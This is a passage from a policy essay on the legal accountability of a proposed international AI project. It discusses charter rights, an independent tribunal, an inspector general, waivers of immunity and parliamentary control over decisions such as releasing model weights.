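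Governments could exploit this. An American agency that needed a warrant to analyse citizens' messages might ask the joint project to do the work and send back the results. *Reid* gives a court good reason to treat that as an American search, but a court could consider the question only if someone found out about the arrangement.

### Remedies to write into the treaty

Almost all human rights treaties are open only to states, so an international body generally cannot join them. Its founding charter could instead give people rights against it. An inspection agency would need rules on privacy, trade secrets and fair hearings for companies it accuses. A joint project would also need rules on free expression and equal treatment, because it would decide who may use its model.

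Those rights would need an independent tribunal. Most such international tribunals hear only complaints from an organisation's own staff, so a blacklisted company or a banned user could not use them. The EU's Court of Justice is a better model because people directly affected by an EU decision can ask it to annul that decision. An AI tribunal would need judges with security clearance and the power to see secret evidence. Member states should appoint them for a single long term, so that no government could punish a judge by refusing to reappoint her.

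A tribunal can act only when someone complains, and people may never learn that a model has secretly profiled them. An inspector general could investigate without a complaint, search the project's logs for forbidden uses, and report to every member's legislature. The office would be much weaker if it reported only to the director it was supposed to check, as many internal watchdogs do.

Members could also waive immunity in advance for certain claims, such as leaked trade secrets, broken contracts and physical injury. Letting the organisation decide case by case is not enough. UN peacekeepers from Nepal brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and about 10,000 people died. The UN rejected the victims' claims for compensation. When they sued in New York, it relied on its immunity and the courts dismissed the case. An AI treaty could cap damages and stop courts from seizing data centres, which would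 meet much of Breyer's concern about discouraging useful work.

Finally, national legislatures could control how their governments vote. Germany's representative in the euro area's rescue fund cannot agree to major decisions without approval from the Bundestag, the German parliament. Members of a joint project could similarly require a vote at home before their representatives agreed to release a model's weights or raise a training limit. Votes in nine legislatures would be slow, and some of the evidence would be too secret for open debate, so small committees with security clearance might have to make many of these decisions. A representative should not need a vote at home to support an emergency pause.
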